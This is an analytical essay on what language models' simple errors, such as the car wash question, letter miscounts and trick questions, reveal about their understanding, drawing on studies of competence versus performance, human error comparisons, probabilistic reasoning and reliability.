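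The models have the fact they fail to use. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, the model never said to drive. With details about the user's car and where it was parked, it said to drive 30% of the time. When the prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action, it was right 85% of the time, although this prompt contained no new information about the car. Writing the point down first helped, as it does with carried digits in arithmetic.

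The remedy was unreliable in longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instruction on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in 6 of 20 attempts with one such prompt and in none of 20 with another. Only the text surrounding the question and the instruction differed.

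The car wash test is a single question, so it can't show how often models make this type of mistake. It also has no matching ordinary question, so a model that always answered "drive" would pass. A proper variant test would need many such questions, each paired with an ordinary one. For example, the car wash question could be paired with one about someone who wants a coffee from a café 50 metres away and should walk.

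The question is also now so well known that a correct answer reveals little. In one Opper poll, Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, chose to drive and cited articles about the car wash test. Newer models will have been trained on those articles. Even so, in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models that included GPT-5.4 Mini, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive.

### Which sensitivities shrank

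Changing the names and numbers in school maths problems mostly no longer affects how well strong models solve them. GPT-4o was already unaffected in 2024, and o1-preview also coped with longer problems. Some of the drop in accuracy reported earlier was either not real or caused by larger numbers in the reworded problems. Later models may have trained on the 5,000 variants Apple published, but GPT-4o's results predate their publication.

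The evidence on formatting is less reassuring. Sclar and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, and newer models are probably less sensitive to small changes such as an added colon. But Długosz and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which rewording still affected answers regardless of a model's size. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the car wash question also fell from 100% to zero because of the text around the question.

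Models struggled longest with questions that resemble a more familiar one. The small kiwis look like a subtraction, and the car wash looks like a choice about distance. In both cases, the model gives an answer that would be sensible for the familiar question but not for the one asked. None of these experiments included GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026, which would very probably get the car wash right, if only because so many people have written about it. A fair test of those models would need unpublished misleading questions.

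## What an error can show about understanding

More than a quarter of the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question chose to walk. We assume they answered too quickly, not that they don't know what a car wash is for, because we already believe they have the relevant ability and we know that people often fail to use what they know. Critics who treat a model's wrong answer as proof that it understands nothing need to explain why the model couldn't also have failed to use an ability it has.

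Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the critics' inference in three steps (two of the four philosophers work at Google):

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one such task.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

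This conclusion is weaker than "the model doesn't understand", and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the inference is sometimes sound. But the inference fails whenever something else explains the error equally well.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965, and Wu and colleagues borrowed it to discuss addition in base 9. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped in performance but still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it. He was writing about programs that classify images, but his argument also applies to language models.

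Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which the babies only had to watch. The babies stared longer at an object that floated in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they did know things fall. Researchers also tried to remove a physical obstacle for a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so they raised him with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle revealed an understanding of falling in the babies, but it didn't reveal an ability to use grammar in Nim.

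Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. First, researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Image classifiers, for example, may label a cat as a dog after changes too small for people to see. When researchers added a simulated retina to the classifiers, the changes needed to cause such errors became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to see a dog. Second, researchers can give people a machine's limitation. Some classifiers label a pattern of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it seems because they have to choose from a fixed list. People given the same kind of list agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Third, researchers can adapt the task to each, as they do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

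Fair comparisons can still show machines doing worse than people. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Limited visual acuity, a restricted list of answers or unsuitable pictures couldn't explain the difference, so Firestone thinks it was real.

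*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide a language model's abilities. The last column adds a similar case from the errors in dispute.

| Obstacle | Their example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires an extra skill | A model gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", but may do worse when asked which sentence is better English | Counting letters that tokens hide |
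| The model has too little room to compute | A model chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few internal steps, and the right one after more | Long multiplication without written steps |
| Another mechanism interferes | A network had learned a general method for a kind of clock arithmetic, but memorised answers still disrupted it | Choosing to walk because the car wash is close |

Supporters of the models could explain away every failure this way, so an excuse should name an obstacle that researchers can remove, and the ability should appear once they remove it. GPT-4o's counting improved when it spelled out words before counting their letters. But ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly and still gave the wrong number of Es, and a Llama model went on using irrelevant details after eight examples had shown it how to ignore them. These two cases are more like Nim's.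 The help also mustn't supply the missing ability, since a prompt that contains the answer can't test whether the model could have found it.

### Two errors that people make

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 50 new questions of this type, such as one about where whales have their gills (they have none). They gave the questions to about 450 people, who missed the false premise in 64% of their answers.

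The same people also tried problems modelled on a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time on these problems.

| | Trick questions answered correctly | Bat-and-ball type problems answered correctly |
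|---|---|---|
| People | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-3, a late version | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | about 95% |

The late version of GPT-3 fell into the traps more often than people did, at rates of 72% and 80%. Much smaller models rarely did, because they couldn't follow the questions well enough. When asked how many days something would take, GPT-1 answered "a lot". The human-like errors appeared as models improved and mostly disappeared as they improved further. An error can therefore be a sign of partial ability, as when a child who has just learned the past-tense rule starts saying "goed".

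People and models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes an older finding related to the Moses illusion: many people don't notice the mistake when a question calls Snoopy, a dog, a cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. People miss the wrong word more easily when its meaning is closer to that of the right one, which suggests that they do compare meanings, but too loosely. A model might do the same, or it might answer "two" because that word often follows questions about animals and the Ark.

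Grzankowski and colleagues see a similar process in how models answer a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother was already dead. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less likely to make this mistake, but think a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly in both cases.

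### Whether models go wrong in a different way

The strongest reply to these comparisons is that people's mistakes follow a pattern that models' mistakes don't share. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this reply into a theory of why exams work. In their account, exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

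In their notation, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* with this property:

if a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

This works only because the set of human misunderstandings is small. If models can misunderstand in other ways, a model could answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

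"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples of it. They also misclassified roughly 28% of the examples they were given, where guessing would have misclassified 50%. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

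The results are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. But Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who knew the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, and reported no comparable scores for people. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a stranger's complaint online. Firestone warns against comparing machines with an idealised person, and Mancoridis and colleagues may have done so. The models also differed in consistency. When asked to check their own examples in a separate conversation, GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time and o3-mini less than 2% of the time.

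The theory also weakens the argument from errors. Critics say that nobody who understood the words would make such mistakes, which is true of people. But if models go wrong in ways that people never do, we can't assume that an error shows the same lack of understanding in a model as in a person, just as we can't assume that a high exam score shows the same understanding.

Evidence about the pattern itself is mixed. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found that models changed their answers when asked again and were biased towards "yes", in ways that people were not. In their 2024 follow-up with Gary Marcus and Elliot Murphy, people got about 90% of a set of short comprehension questions right and did better than every model tested.

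*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated that test with 120 new people. A typical item states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and asks whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, though many people would guess that somebody kissed her back. People got 85% right when they could reread the statements and 73% when they couldn't. GPT-4 did better than the people who couldn't reread, which is the comparison Rakshit and colleagues prefer. That comparison seems generous to the models, which can consult the whole text at any time, but GPT-5 did better than both groups.

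They also asked people to re-mark 840 longer answers that models had written for the 2024 study. At least four in five judges agreed that 191 answers originally marked wrong were right, and that 54 marked right were wrong. Some of the evidence for un-humanlike errors therefore came from mistakes in the marking.

Other comparisons find both similarities and differences. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that models and people both reason worse when a problem is abstract or conflicts with common beliefs, but make different mistakes on a harder puzzle about testing a rule. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) found that four older models weren't consistently fooled by sentences that fool people. *CogBattery* (2026), which covers 13 kinds of psychological experiment, reports that a change in the task can shift a model's responses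 in the same direction as people's even when the model makes different errors. It also reports that larger models aren't consistently more like people.

The most detailed comparison so far found a closer resemblance between human and model errors. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They started with a program that solves each puzzle and had a language model suggest small changes to it. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or a reasoning model had given. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers in each group. Both people and models tended to choose rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples, such as picking the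 rightmost object instead of the rarest. The method can find only mistakes that are close to the right rule, so the other half may be less alike.

### How much one error is worth

A little probability helps to separate strong evidence from weak. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't understand a certain kind of question, where "understand" means working from what the question means rather than from how such questions usually go. After seeing an answer, they should update like this:

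odds against understanding afterwards = odds against before × P(answer | no understanding) / P(answer | understanding)

The table applies this to four observations, using invented figures and starting from a 50% chance of understanding each time.

| Observation | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Chance of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It miscounts the letters in a word | 0.80 | 0.90 | 47% |
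| Its answer changes when only the names change | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |
| It solves a riddle that is all over the web | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| It solves a hard problem unlike any published one | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |

The miscount is weak evidence about whether a system understands, because a system that can't see the letters would have trouble counting them with or without understanding. Solving the famous riddle is also weak evidence, since a system without understanding could have memorised the answer. Critics often rightly discount successes that don't require understanding, but the same reasoning applies equally to errors that a system with understanding could also make.

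A long list of errors can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors can share a cause. Once a model has miscounted one of ten words affected by the same cause, it will probably miscount the others whether or not it understands them, so the other nine errors add little evidence. Treating all ten as independent would wrongly lower the estimated chance of understanding to about 24%.

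Most of the dispute is about the figures. Experiments can narrow it by showing how often an error occurs when its suspected cause is absent.

### Repairs inside the model and around it

Bender wrote in 2026 that companies would do well to send arithmetic to a calculator. This is sensible, but a correct answer is then no evidence that the model can multiply. It may still be evidence that the model understood the question. Suppose a user asks how much carpet to buy for three rooms and gives their sizes. If the company's software detects the arithmetic and sends it to the calculator, the model has contributed nothing. But if the model works out that it has to multiply each room's length by its width and add the results, and then writes the request to the calculator, it has done the part that depends on understanding the question. We give engineers credit for the same work even when they use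 a calculator.

The simplest way to tell the two kinds of repair apart is to switch off everything outside the model and ask again:

| Repair | What it changes | If the addition is switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or web search | The system around the model | The old error can return |
| Program that checks links | The system around the model | Invented links return |
| Better instructions in the prompt | The text the model responds to | The old error can return |
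| Training that also rewards correct column totals | The model's parameters | The model still multiplies correctly |
| Reasoning training | The model's parameters and its habits | The model still writes out its steps |

When a model reasons in writing, it produces every step itself, so the text it relies on is not outside help. Limiting it to one-word answers tests how much it can do at once, as banning pencil and paper would with a person.

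A repair that changes the parameters doesn't necessarily supply understanding either. Developers may have trained the model on one question, as may have happened with the model that could count the letters in "strawberry" but not in "blueberry". Some models that learned to reverse facts seem to store each fact twice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that has memorised a huge table of sums. It would get all of those right without being competent at addition, because it couldn't do any others. They add that a model with a general method is competent even if its method is nothing like ours. Whether a repair supplies understanding therefore depends on how far it extends beyond the cases used to make it.

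### Elementary errors beside research results

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are shortcuts for calculating the determinant of a large grid, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line.

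No text contained such a proof, so the models can't have copied it, though they may well have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do. That makes it very hard to argue that their reasoning is a surface pattern that breaks down on unfamiliar problems. It doesn't refute Bender, who could say that a proof consists entirely of form. Marcus could ask how much of the result depended on the software around the models. If a proof checker rejected thousands of bad attempts, the checker would account for part of the success.

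*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations that might each take a leading expert up to a day. The model got the right final answer to 49. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. An "error" on a test is only a mismatch with the answer key, and as models become more capable than the people who write the keys, more of the mismatches will come from mistakes in the key.

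Comparing these results with a chatbot's failure to count the Es in "seventeen" is weak evidence about any single system, because the chatbot's voice mode ran on an older model. A better example is GPT-5.2, which never chose to drive to the car wash in ten attempts, at a time when leading models were already solving hard mathematics problems.

Such a combination is possible because what is easy for people is only loosely related to what is easy for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that, in a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong.

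Understanding may therefore not be a single quantity that a model has or lacks. A model can have a working grasp of algebra but no habit of checking where the car is. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the related problem of how finely to define an ability. No machine could meet a definition that included every human quirk, but a chess computer could meet one that was loose enough.

### Errors that matter for other reasons

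Someone who relies on a model to add up an invoice needs the total to be right, but doesn't need to know whether the model understands the invoice. A pocket calculator adds reliably without understanding anything, and a tired accountant who understands the invoice may still get the total wrong.

For users, the important questions are how often a system fails, how much harm a failure does and whether they can predict it. Predictability was a particular weakness of earlier models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models did better on questions that people find easy, but that the larger models had no range of easy questions on which they made no errors, so users couldn't avoid errors by keeping to simple requests.

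A score can be impressive evidence of ability without being a good guarantee of reliability. Getting 49 out of 50 physics problems right is remarkable, but a cash register that got one sale in 50 wrong would be useless. With only 50 problems, the result is also compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. A hospital might find even an error rate of one in a thousand unacceptable, though we could infer very little about understanding from it.

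### What would count against each view

Whether errors shrink or persist means something different on each of the three views.

| View | If an error shrinks | If an error persists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | No problem if a tool or memorised answers explain it; a serious problem if the unaided model also handles new variants | Supports the view only if ordinary causes such as tokens are absent |
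| Repairable-fault | Supports the view if someone named the cause first and related errors shrink too | Counts against the view if the error survives the removal of its supposed cause |
| Training-statistics | No problem if rare cases remain harder than common ones | Supports the view only if rare cases are the ones that persist |

Bender and Koller said in advance what would count against the prediction-only view when they made their forecast about "three plus five equals", which failed. Bender now treats "stochastic parrot" as a description rather than a hypothesis, but Marcus still makes predictions that could turn out wrong. He predicted that simple failures of image generators would be easy to find at the end of 2027. This would be a better test if he had fixed the prompts and the number of attempts as well as the date.

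Scott Alexander's bet about image generators could have proved wrong the view that such errors are repairable faults. That view is harder to test when its supporters explain an error only after the fact. They first blamed miscounted letters on the way models read text as tokens. When models given single letters did no better, they blamed the difficulty of counting in one step. These explanations may both be right, but someone who can always suggest another cause will never have to admit that a fault is permanent. To avoid this, supporters would have to name the cause before the repair and say which related errors the repair should also fix.

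The training-statistics view predicts precisely where errors will occur but not how many there will be, so a model could improve a hundredfold without refuting it. McCoy and colleagues could make the view easier to refute by predicting how much accuracy falls on rare tasks. They might predict, for example, that across a hundred ordinary tasks, each with a common and a rare version of equal difficulty, accuracy will be at least five percentage points lower on the rare versions. If a model with no tools then did equally well on both, the view would no longer be a credible explanation for the errors that users actually meet.
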